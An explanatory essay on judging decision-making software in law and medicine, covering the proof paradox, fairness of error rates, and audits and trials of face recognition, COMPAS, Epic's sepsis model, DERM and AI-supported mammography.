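The standard counterexample is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. This was because hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept many of them alive. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home asthmatic patients who needed intensive care. Testing would not have revealed the problem, because the patients in the test data had received the extra care too. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the case, preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight given to asthma.

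London replies that the model correctly predicted who dies under current care, and that the mistake would be to use it to answer a different question. London would approve each system only for the task on which it has been tested, preferably in a trial against ordinary care. So both sides agree that accuracy on old records would not have justified sending patients home. They disagree about how a hospital would discover the problem. A trial might have revealed it, at some risk to the asthmatic patients taking part. A doctor reading a transparent model could have spotted it in minutes, but only because the error contradicted something doctors already knew.

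A 2025 review of the dispute, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds the case against unexplained systems compelling when the systems act autonomously, but not for medical AI in general. That distinction is sensible because a doctor who reviews the output has at least a chance of catching an error like the asthma one. In some fields, requiring a transparent model may sacrifice little accuracy. *Psychological AI* describes a method for predicting failure to appear in court that selects a few factors and rounds their weights, sacrificing precision to predict better.

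### What an average leaves out

A system can make fewer total errors and still leave one group worse off. In this invented example, 10,000 people need a decision and 1,000 of them belong to a minority. Human decision-makers are wrong 6% of the time for both groups. The software is wrong 3% of the time for the majority and 13% of the time for the minority.

| Who decides | Errors, majority | Errors, minority | Total |
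|---|---|---|---|
| People | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Software | 270 | 130 | 400 |
| Software for the majority, people for the minority | 270 | 60 | 330 |

Switching everyone to software cuts total errors by a third but more than doubles errors for the minority. Even someone who cares only about the total should prefer the mixed policy in the last row. Hospitals can do something similar, as NHS England does with its extra human check for patients with black or brown skin, but a criminal court could hardly use different procedures for defendants of different races.

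The best reply to this objection is that human errors are uneven too, and the New York simulations suggest they may be more so. Whether software is less fair than the people it would replace has to be measured. But some unfairness remains even if the statistics are correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes a court that starts from a higher probability of guilt for members of one demographic group. Innocent members of that group then face a higher risk of conviction than other innocent people on the same evidence, and greater overall accuracy does not compensate them for it.

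Another objection is that a defendant can question a witness about how far away the culprit was and how good the light was, but can't cross-examine a statistic such as "the system is right 95% of the time". A defendant can usually dispute the choice of group, however, because every person belongs to many groups with different averages. Police caught Charles Shonubi at a New York airport in 1991 with 427 grams of heroin in his digestive tract. To estimate how much he had smuggled on earlier trips, the prosecution's expert used the quantities that customs had found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport, and calculated a 99% chance that the total exceeded two kilograms. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, but nobody based an estimate on data about toll collectors. A rival expert objected that the data might not fit Shonubi's earlier trips, because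 beginners probably carry less than experienced smugglers.

Defendants can contest an average error rate, but they need expertise and access to the data. A witness's reliability is also a kind of average, and a lawyer tries to show that it doesn't apply to the case at hand. People who value a hearing only because it exposes mistakes could accept replacing it with sufficiently accurate software, but those who think the accused has a right to answer the case will not accept this at any error rate.

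Some errors are also worse than others, and criminal courts already don't try to minimise the total number. A court that cared only about its average error rate would convict everyone who was more likely guilty than not, because a threshold of 0.5 for the probability of guilt gives the lowest expected share of wrong verdicts, whatever the mix of cases. Defenders of the comparative argument can accept this and require software to cause less total harm than people do, instead of making fewer errors. This works wherever people can agree on how much harm each error does, but they disagree, for example, about whether a murder charge should require a higher probability of guilt than a charge of petty theft.

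The argument that a low average error rate is enough is weakest for systems that improve the average by getting better at the least serious cases. Suppose that of every 100 skin cancers in a clinic, 90 are basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely kill, and 10 are melanomas. Dermatologists catch 81 of the carcinomas and 9 of the melanomas, for a total of 90. A program catches 88 carcinomas and 6 melanomas, for a total of 94. The program has higher overall sensitivity, but a patient with melanoma is much worse off with it.

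A hospital could test melanomas separately, as the New York researchers did with violent crime, but it would need enough cases. With only ten melanomas, the difference between nine and six could easily be chance. A hospital can also only test categories that somebody has thought of, and before the pneumonia study few people would have thought to ask whether a model underrated the risk from asthma.

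### Ninety-nine guilty prisoners

These objections are arguments for using a better statistic. But a puzzle known as the proof paradox suggests that even a perfect statistic might not be enough to decide guilt.

In a hypothetical case that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. There were no tickets, and no witness can say who paid. Each spectator is 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher, and civil courts normally ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not. Yet it would be odd if the organisers could win a lawsuit against any spectator they chose. In Charles Nesson's prisoner case, from 1979, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard while one takes no part, and there is no further evidence. Any prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, well above the 91% threshold that Blackstone's ratio implies.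 Most people who consider the case still think a court should not convict.

Suppose 99 of 100 prisoners attacked a guard. It is puzzling that this statistic alone is not enough to convict one of them, because courts convict on weaker evidence. Smith points out in *Against Legal Probabilism* that eyewitness identifications may carry a higher risk of error than 1%. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that statistics lack a causal link to the particular defendant. An honest witness names a prisoner because that prisoner attacked the guard, whereas the figure of 99 in 100 would be the same whichever prisoner had stood aside.

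Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, develop the related idea of sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Someone with a one-in-a-million lottery ticket can be almost certain, before seeing the result, that it lost. But they do not know that it did, and would believe the same if it had won. An owner who has read the losing result in a newspaper does know, even if the chance of a misprint makes them just as likely to be wrong, because the newspaper would probably have printed the ticket's number if it had won. Similarly, a verdict based on a reliable witness is sensitive, unlike one based on the share of guilty prisoners in the yard.

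By this test, MiDAS's findings of fraud in Michigan were often insensitive, because the software would have accused many claimants whether or not they had meant to deceive. A correct face match is more sensitive, because if another man had been on the footage, the software would have compared a different face and probably not returned the same person. But sensitivity does not guarantee accuracy, because a search of a large database may return dozens of innocent people even when it is very unlikely to return any particular one.

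Enoch and colleagues do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose which of two criminal justice systems their children will live under. One convicts only when the court knows the defendant is guilty, and the other convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. They distrust statistical evidence for a practical reason, which they illustrate with John, who is deciding whether to gatecrash a stadium. If the court will convict him based on the share of gatecrashers in the crowd, buying a ticket won't protect him, so he has no legal incentive to buy one. A benefit agency that accused people because of where they lived would weaken the incentive to be honest in the same way.

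The incentive argument has gaps, some of which its proponents acknowledge. Some offenders know that no crime will occur unless they commit it, so if they refrain, there will be no statistics to convict them. Smith considers the assumptions about deterrence rather speculative. Others have looked for a better account of what the evidence lacks. Michael Pardo prefers a related property called safety, which roughly means that the belief could not easily have been wrong. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, doubt that safety has the value he gives it. *Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes* finds three recent proposals of this type inadequate and suggests turning to values instead.

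### A defence of convicting on probability

Legal probabilists hold that a standard of proof is a threshold of probability, a view Hedden and Colyvan (2019) defend in *Legal Probabilism*. Smith describes how they and others respond to the paradox. If the probabilities are well calibrated, so that defendants with a 95% probability of guilt are guilty 95% of the time, a 95% threshold guarantees that at most one convicted person in 20 is innocent. No rule about the type of evidence offers such a guarantee. The prisoner is very probably guilty, so acquitting him would very probably free a killer. Hedden and Colyvan describe the reluctance to convict as an intuition and suggest that there may be no objection in principle to convicting him.

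Some courts come close to accepting that a high enough probability of guilt justifies a conviction. Police sometimes find a suspect only by running DNA from a crime scene through a database, and American appellate courts have upheld convictions that rested on such a match alone. One Missouri judge considered the evidence sufficient where the estimated chance that the material came from someone else was one in a quintillion. Philosophers disagree about whether this is bare statistical evidence, since a DNA match, unlike a count of how many people in a crowd are guilty, depends on who left the blood. In *Just probabilities*, Lee-Stronach (2023) tries to keep the probability threshold while accommodating Thomson's point, by arguing that establishing the relevant probability requires a causal analysis as well as statistics.

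Smith's objection does not depend on what counts as knowledge. In Smith's example, 100 people each carry a television out of a shop, and the till records only one payment. If the court convicts Joe, one of the 100, because he is 99% likely to be a thief, it must in fairness convict the other 99 on the same evidence. It would then have convicted 100 people of 99 thefts, knowing that one of them was innocent. Smith compares this to framing an innocent person to calm a riot, which few people would accept even if it did much good. Probabilists can reply that every working justice system convicts some innocent people, but Smith considers tolerating a risk of mistakes morally different from convicting a group that certainly includes an innocent person.

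Software makes that distinction harder to maintain. A jury weighs one case at a time and has no measured error rate. If an agency accuses 10,000 claimants based on a score with a known 1% rate of false accusations, it can expect, before it sends the first letter, that about 100 of them are innocent. It is still only taking a risk, because in theory all 10,000 could be guilty. But unless someone examines each case further, the agency is in practice in nearly the same position as the court with the 100 televisions.

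Refusing to act on statistics can also harm people. In the standard civil example, a bus injures someone in a town where one company owns 80% of the buses, and there is no other evidence of whose bus it was. If the court rejects the statistic, the injured person gets nothing. Ross surveys the debate in *Recent work on the proof paradox* and argues elsewhere that such a refusal can itself be unjust, a position he calls heretical among recent philosophers.

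### The same statistic in a clinic

Doctors routinely act on bare statistics. *On Evidence, Medical and Legal* quotes William Osler's description of medicine as an "art of probabilities". Suppose that 100 guests ate at a wedding and 99 of them caught a dangerous infection, which a cheap and harmless drug will cure. No test can show who escaped it. The doctor should treat all 100, even knowing that one is healthy. Smith's argument relies on it being wrong to convict everybody, so it doesn't apply here, where there is nothing wrong with treating everybody.

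Part of the paradox also applies to diagnosis. The doctor doesn't know that a particular guest is infected, just as a jury doesn't know that a particular prisoner is guilty. When Amit Pundik pointed out that people readily accept statistics in diagnosis, Enoch and colleagues replied that acting on a belief is different from knowing it to be true. People are as reluctant to say that the doctor knows as they are to say that the jury knows, but they have little reluctance about the doctor acting on the statistics.

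Their account of incentives predicts this. People don't decide whether to catch an infection based on what evidence a doctor will accept, so relying on statistics does not distort anyone's incentives. The cases also differ in who benefits, because a guest who takes the drug unnecessarily would have been helped by it if infected, whereas an innocent prisoner is jailed for other people's benefit. The guest can also refuse the drug. Prescribing it accuses no one, while convicting the prisoner publicly blames them for killing a guard.

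The same unease returns when a medical decision resembles a punishment, which supports the idea that those differences explain the contrast. Few people would let a psychiatrist confine a patient solely because 99% of people with the same records had become violent. If a paediatrician reported parents for abuse only because most injuries of that type result from abuse, innocent parents would have the same complaint as the innocent prisoner. Conversely, a detective who uses a weak face match to decide whose alibi to check acts more like the doctor, if the check is brief and private.

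Bail decisions fall between verdicts and diagnoses. *Precision justice* describes how practitioners justify risk scores in much the same way as personalised medicine is justified: the tool compares a defendant with records of similar people to find the most effective intervention. The analogy is fair when the intervention is counselling or a text message about the court date. But a defendant whom a judge jails because of the score has not been found guilty and cannot refuse, and he bears the harm while others get most of the benefit.

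## Audits of systems in use

Most of the error rates in the arguments so far are invented. Auditors measure real ones by running a system on cases whose answers they already know, or by waiting for the answers to emerge and counting the errors. A police force can learn from an audit how often its face search returns innocent people, and which people, but not what would have happened without the software. A witness might have named the same burglar a week later, or detectives might still have arrested the wrong man. Finding out requires comparing cases handled with and without the system, and auditors rarely have both.

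### Britain's police face search

In December 2025 the UK government published the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, needed pictures of people whose identities were certain, so it used 401 volunteers, some from agencies for actors and film extras and some from the police cadets. It mixed their pictures with about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and ethnicity (Asian, black or white). In 3,513 searches the database held another picture of the volunteer, which the software should have found. In another 3,914 it held none, so anyone the software returned was the wrong person.

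With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but it also returned strangers whenever the volunteer was missing from the database. The laboratory therefore repeated the count at five thresholds. The table's four middle columns show how many of every 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database return at least one innocent person.

| Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Right person found, if in the database |
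|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1,160 | 4,370 | 5,100 | 7,160 | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 240 | 1,860 | 2,370 | 3,850 | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 400 | 550 | 990 | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 120 | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for black volunteers. Nearly all the false matches for black volunteers involved women, whose rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for black men. The standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate, as would be expected if one volunteer's pictures had produced all the false matches in that group. The ratios of the other groups' rates to the white rate are therefore very uncertain, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

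At a threshold of 0.85, the rate of wrong matches for black women fell to 1.2%, and at 0.90 the software returned no wrong person for any group. Zero errors in 3,914 searches is compatible with a true rate of about 8 in 10,000, or more, because the searches reused the same 401 faces. The strictest threshold also made the software miss more people in some groups than in others. At 0.90, it found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the black ones. A missed match helps a guilty person and harms the victims of crimes that go unsolved.

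The test database was about a hundredth the size of the real one. It was also balanced, which the real one is unlikely to be. Black women account for about 1% of arrests in the figures the laboratory cites. If they also make up 1% of the 19 million custody images, the police hold about 190,000 pictures of them, six times as many as in the test. Suppose a black woman can only be confused with other black women, and each picture is a separate chance of a false match. A search at 0.80 for a black woman who isn't in the database would then return a false match about half the time. The real database would have more than 400 times as many white men as the test did, so their false match rate could rise by a much larger factor. The gap between the groups might therefore be narrower in practice.

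The people at risk from these errors are those whose pictures the police already hold. The laboratory estimated who would wrongly appear at the top of the list, at a threshold of 0.70, if police searched for people who were not in the database, with each group searched for in proportion to its arrests. Black women would make up 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the false candidates, while white men would make up 69% of the people searched for and 29% of the false candidates.

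### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered an increase in the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. Its documents record that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches yielding a possible match from 56% to 14%.

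That drop is hard to interpret. Out of every 10,000 searches, 4,200 that would have produced a possible match no longer did. The police lost thousands of good leads if the missing candidates were mostly culprits filmed by bad cameras, but mainly avoided wasted work if they were mostly strangers. The laboratory's results suggest they were mostly strangers, because raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven correct matches in every hundred. But the laboratory's pictures were sharp, and photographers retook most of those that were blurred or showed closed eyes. Genuine matches from doorbell cameras will tend to score lower, so a strict threshold would discard more of them. Investigating a sample of the lost candidates and counting how many were the right person would settle the matter.

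Poor-quality images are common among both the photos police search with and the photos they search against. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* describes a review in which Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectors judged a "sizeable portion" of custody images from 2019 to 2024 unusable for forensic face recognition.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. However, the government's *Summary* reports that at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software achieved this at thresholds of roughly 0.80 and below, but not at 0.85. Unless the police setting has changed since, it is probably one at which innocent black and Asian people come up much more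 often than innocent white people.

Ministers heard about the bias in October 2024, according to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, and the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing not to have been told earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. A suspect the software picked out in the meantime could not have cited the findings either.

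### The replacement software

Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database used by police ran version 5.5 of the software when 5.9 was current. Cognitec says its upgrades have significantly reduced bias. Rather than upgrade, the Home Office bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia, for its planned national face-matching service.

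The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of Idemia's software on the same volunteers. The lowest similarity score for two pictures of the same person was 3,981, and the highest for two different people was 3,051. With any threshold between those scores, the software missed nobody and made no false matches.

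A perfect result mostly means the test was too easy to expose the software's weaknesses. In a database of 19 million pictures, the best-scoring stranger will score above 3,051, and some genuine matches from blurred footage will score below 3,981. The laboratory also found the safe range using the same pictures on which it reported perfect accuracy.

Bias is easier to assess at thresholds where the software makes mistakes. At a threshold that gave Idemia's algorithm an overall false positive identification rate of 2%, the rate was 1.5% for white volunteers and 3.8% for black women, and the laboratory did not find the differences between groups statistically significant. Cognitec's software, at an overall rate of 2.7%, had rates of 0.04% for white volunteers and 9.9% for black women. Idemia's new algorithm therefore seems to make fewer errors and to spread them much more evenly between groups.

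The Home Office planned an operational test of a replacement facial recognition algorithm for early 2026 and expected to put it into service that year. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). This suggests that the replacement had not taken over by the time of the inspection.

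Police also use live systems, which compare passers-by with a watchlist, and the same volunteers had walked past police cameras in central London in 2022. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives false alert rates, at a threshold of 55, of 1 in 5,700 for a watchlist of 18,000 people and 1 in 57,000 for a watchlist of 1,800. Both are extrapolations from a test with a watchlist of 180,000, in which only three volunteers set off a false alert. With 18,000 people on the watchlist, the system was equitable by the laboratory's criteria at a threshold of 55 but not at 50. Describing a face recognition product as biased or unbiased therefore makes little sense without stating its settings.

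None of these tests included the officers who check the candidates, but the inspectors did look at that part of the process. According to Bot Mutiny's account, some investigators did not know that a match is only intelligence, and others acted on a match without making enough further enquiries, though officers relied too heavily on the results in only a small number of cases. Some users had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces in them. Forces had also kept custody images that they should have deleted, which exposes people who should not be in the database to false matches.

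CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face comparison software, reports that the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. That share depends on the match threshold and does not measure accuracy.

### The dispute over COMPAS

A face search is right or wrong on the day it is run, but auditors of a risk score must wait to see whether people reoffend. In 2016, reporters at the American news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and looked up who was charged with a new crime within two years. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

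| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new charge | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| of whom COMPAS had flagged | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| New charge | 1,901 | 966 |
| of whom COMPAS had flagged | 1,369 (72%) | 505 (52%) |
| Share of flagged people with a new charge | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased because, among defendants who faced no new charge, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a flag meant nearly the same thing for both groups, since about six in ten flagged defendants in each group faced a new charge. Both figures were correct and came from the same table.

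The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why they could both be right. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, s the sensitivity of the score, and v the share of flagged people who reoffend. In a group of n people, the score correctly flags s × p × n. For every v correct flags there are 1 − v wrong ones, so the number of false positives is s × p × n × (1 − v)/v. Dividing by the n × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

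False positive rate = s × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

Suppose that in each of two groups, a risk score flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. If half of the first group reoffends, the score's false positive rate there is 40%. If 40% of the second group reoffends, the rate there is 27%. When groups reoffend at different rates, a score can't have the same false positive rate, the same false negative rate and the same share of flagged people who reoffend in both groups, unless it makes no false positives or catches no reoffenders. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores with many levels rather than a yes or no.

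The developers could have equalised the false positive rates by using a higher threshold for black defendants, but then a flag would have meant a higher risk for a black defendant than for a white one, and more black reoffenders would have gone unflagged. Which kind of equality matters more is not a mathematical question. Defendants who would not reoffend have most reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge needs to know what a score means for the person in court.

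It does not vindicate the score either. The base rates in the table are rates of new charges, and some crimes never lead to a charge. If police in the county were more likely to arrest black residents for the same conduct, policing would explain part of the difference in base rates. The score could then predict charges equally well for both groups and still overstate how much crime black defendants commit.

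In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found an error in ProPublica's own audit. ProPublica had kept people it had followed for less than two years if they had reoffended, but dropped them if they had not. This inflated the reoffending rate by about a quarter. The false positive rates, ProPublica's main finding, were almost unchanged, but the error made flags look more reliable than they were, which had helped Northpointe.

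The dispute drew attention away from how poorly COMPAS predicted for everyone. In a 2018 experiment, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave online workers short descriptions of 1,000 of the Broward defendants. The workers' pooled answers were right 67% of the time, about the same as COMPAS at 65%. A formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions did about as well. The formula's success is more damaging to COMPAS than the workers' result, because a court could have calculated the formula by hand.

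Later validations of risk scores have been more favorable overall, but differences between groups remain a problem. In 2021 Sarah Desmarais and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools and found good predictive accuracy overall, but much less evidence on how accuracy varied by race and sex. That year the US Justice Department rechecked PATTERN, a score that affects which federal prisoners can earn early release, and found that it overpredicted general reoffending among black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white ones. Staff had also put thousands of prisoners in the wrong risk category by applying the tool incorrectly, which an audit of the formula alone would miss.

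### The sepsis alarm

The best-known audit in medicine examined a model from Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals. The model scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs prompt treatment. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before outside researchers published a large test.

Andrew Wong and colleagues evaluated Epic's sepsis prediction model in a 2021 study of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, including 843 of those with sepsis. Its sensitivity was therefore 33%, and 12% of its alerts were correct. It classified 80% of all stays correctly, compared with the 93% that would have been correct if it had never raised an alert.

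Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, much better than the 0.63 that Wong and colleagues found. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, so random guessing would give 0.5. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model to their own patients before using it. That is reasonable advice, but it also means that hospitals could learn little from Epic's figures about the model they were buying.

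Doctors had already recognised many of the cases, so sensitivity does not measure how useful the alerts were. Among the patients whom the model caught, Wong and colleagues counted 183 who had not received antibiotics in good time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. This is an upper limit on how many patients the alerts could have helped to get antibiotics sooner, since a doctor who gets 37 other alerts for each useful one may well ignore the useful one.

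In 2022 Epic overhauled its sepsis model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own records. Epic also changed the definition of when sepsis begins and made the model depend less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. A model that uses those orders as an input can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects an infection.

In 2023, Patrick Lyons and colleagues tested the original sepsis model at nine hospitals in one network. The area under the curve ranged from 0.55 to 0.73, so a good result at one hospital did not guarantee a good result at another. In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues at the University of Michigan counted only the scores that the model gave before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and the area under the curve was 0.62. When they also excluded scores given after doctors had begun to act on suspected sepsis, the model did about as well as chance.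 These results apply to the original version, and a hospital that has retrained the new version needs to test it separately.

### Patients whom DERM sends home

DERM, the skin cancer classifier that can discharge patients on its own, has much better figures than the sepsis model. Researchers at the University of York reviewed the evidence for NICE and reported a sensitivity of about 96% for skin cancer and a specificity of about 65%, based largely on DERM's use in British hospitals. At NICE's base rate of 6%, 10,000 referred patients would include 600 with cancer, and DERM would fail to flag about 24 of them. The reviewers estimated that around half of patients could go home without seeing a dermatologist. That is fewer than the specificity implies, partly because DERM also refers patients with pre-cancerous lesions and cannot assess some other lesions.

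Hospitals tend to advertise a more impressive number, the share of cleared patients who are free of the disease, which is always high when the disease is rare. Chelsea and Westminster, a London hospital trust, has described DERM as 99.9% accurate in ruling out melanoma, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers. If 200 of 10,000 patients had melanoma, and DERM cleared 5,000 patients and was right about 99.9% of those, it would have missed 5 of the 200 melanomas. Its sensitivity would be 97.5%, which is good but less impressive than 99.9%.

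Whether 24 missed cancers in 10,000 patients is acceptable depends on how many cancers dermatologists would miss, and on how much sooner the other patients are seen because the queue is shorter. NICE asked for further evidence, including better comparisons with dermatologists working from photographs and more data on black and brown skin. Skin cancer is rare in people with dark skin, so even a busy clinic will take a long time to collect enough cases to measure sensitivity in this group.

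The sensitivity figure is less certain than it looks because laboratories don't confirm every diagnosis. They examine only the lesions that doctors remove, and doctors remove the ones that worry them. For most of the others, the data treat a dermatologist's opinion as the correct answer. If DERM and the dermatologist both mistake a melanoma for a harmless mole, the audit counts DERM's answer as correct.

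Missed cancers are harder to detect when DERM is used autonomously. As long as a dermatologist checks every benign result, the hospital learns of some of DERM's misses within days. Once patients go straight home, it learns of a miss only if the patient seeks care again, perhaps a year later or at a different hospital. Linking discharge records to the national cancer registry would eventually identify many of these cases. A hospital could also keep sending a random sample of discharged patients to a dermatologist, but the sample would have to be large. If 24 of every 5,000 discharged patients had cancer, a check of 500 would find two or three on average, even if the dermatologist made no mistakes, and about one such check in eleven would find none.

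## Trials in which people decide with an algorithm's help

An audit of DERM counts the cancers that the software misses. But if a dermatologist checks every result, the patient's diagnosis depends on both DERM and the dermatologist. Together they may do better than DERM alone if the dermatologist catches its mistakes, or worse than the dermatologist alone if a "benign" result discourages the dermatologist from looking again.

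Trials can measure this joint decision. Researchers randomly assign each case either to a doctor or judge who has the software's output or to one who does not. With enough cases, the two groups will have about the same share of difficult ones, so a large difference in results is probably due to the software. Researchers can also follow people afterwards and count the cancers found later, or the defendants who fail to appear in court.

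### Mammograms in Sweden

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors read images comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, because randomized trials have tested it in both. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the main results of MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomized 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

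In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, software called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. According to Lund University, whose researchers took part, the software also marked suspicious findings on the images. Because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, the software never cleared anyone by itself.

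The table combines figures from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) and epocrates with detection rates from a review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. An interval cancer is one found after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Some interval cancers were visible on the mammogram and some grew later, so counting them gives only a rough estimate of false negatives.

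| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found more cancers in the AI-supported group without more false alarms. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do with AI support.

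The difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other, a reduction of 12%, but counts this small are compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. The trial set out only to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new arrangement was not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, and it succeeded.

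The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it may partly reflect overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI-supported group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Since random assignment should have given both groups nearly the same number of cancers, most of the additional ones would not have been diagnosed before the next screening appointment. Some would have been found then, at a later stage, and others might never have caused symptoms. Finding a harmless cancer raises the sensitivity figure and leads to unnecessary treatment.

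In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel thinks the benefit is probably real, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI-supported group also had fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds, such as large tumours. It is still unknown whether fewer women will die.

MASAI compared two complete screening procedures, so it can't separate the effects of the risk scores, the marks on the images, and changes in how the radiologists read. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that sorting scans by risk may shift radiologists' thresholds without their noticing, because the high-risk group contains far more cancers than an ordinary day's list. Other procedures have also done well in less rigorous studies. ScreenTrustCAD put the same women's scans through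 each procedure it compared. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer, but neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. In a Korean programme that normally uses one reader, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women.

A hospital that buys the software now will also get a different version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on old mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer version 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms of the cancers that didn't get the top score. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so the upgrade seems to help mostly with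 cancers that radiologists were already finding.

### Difficult cases on a computer

Microsoft's MAI-DxO attempts the whole of diagnosis, whereas the software tested in MASAI helps with one narrow task. The company published its results in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO uses a language model to simulate a panel of doctors. For example, one doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, and another argues against the one ranked first. The panel starts from a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it settles on a diagnosis.

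According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians who could consult textbooks and online references scored 36%, and those who could not scored 22%. On more typical cases from emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

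These large differences are good evidence that the system can work through a case file better than a generalist can. But MAI-DxO and the physicians worked separately, so the study did not measure how well a doctor would decide with the system's help. A doctor who saw the system's answer might accept it when it was right and reject it when it was wrong, or do the opposite. The study also compared MAI-DxO with individual physicians, not with the teams of specialists to whom a generalist would normally refer a patient with a baffling disease.

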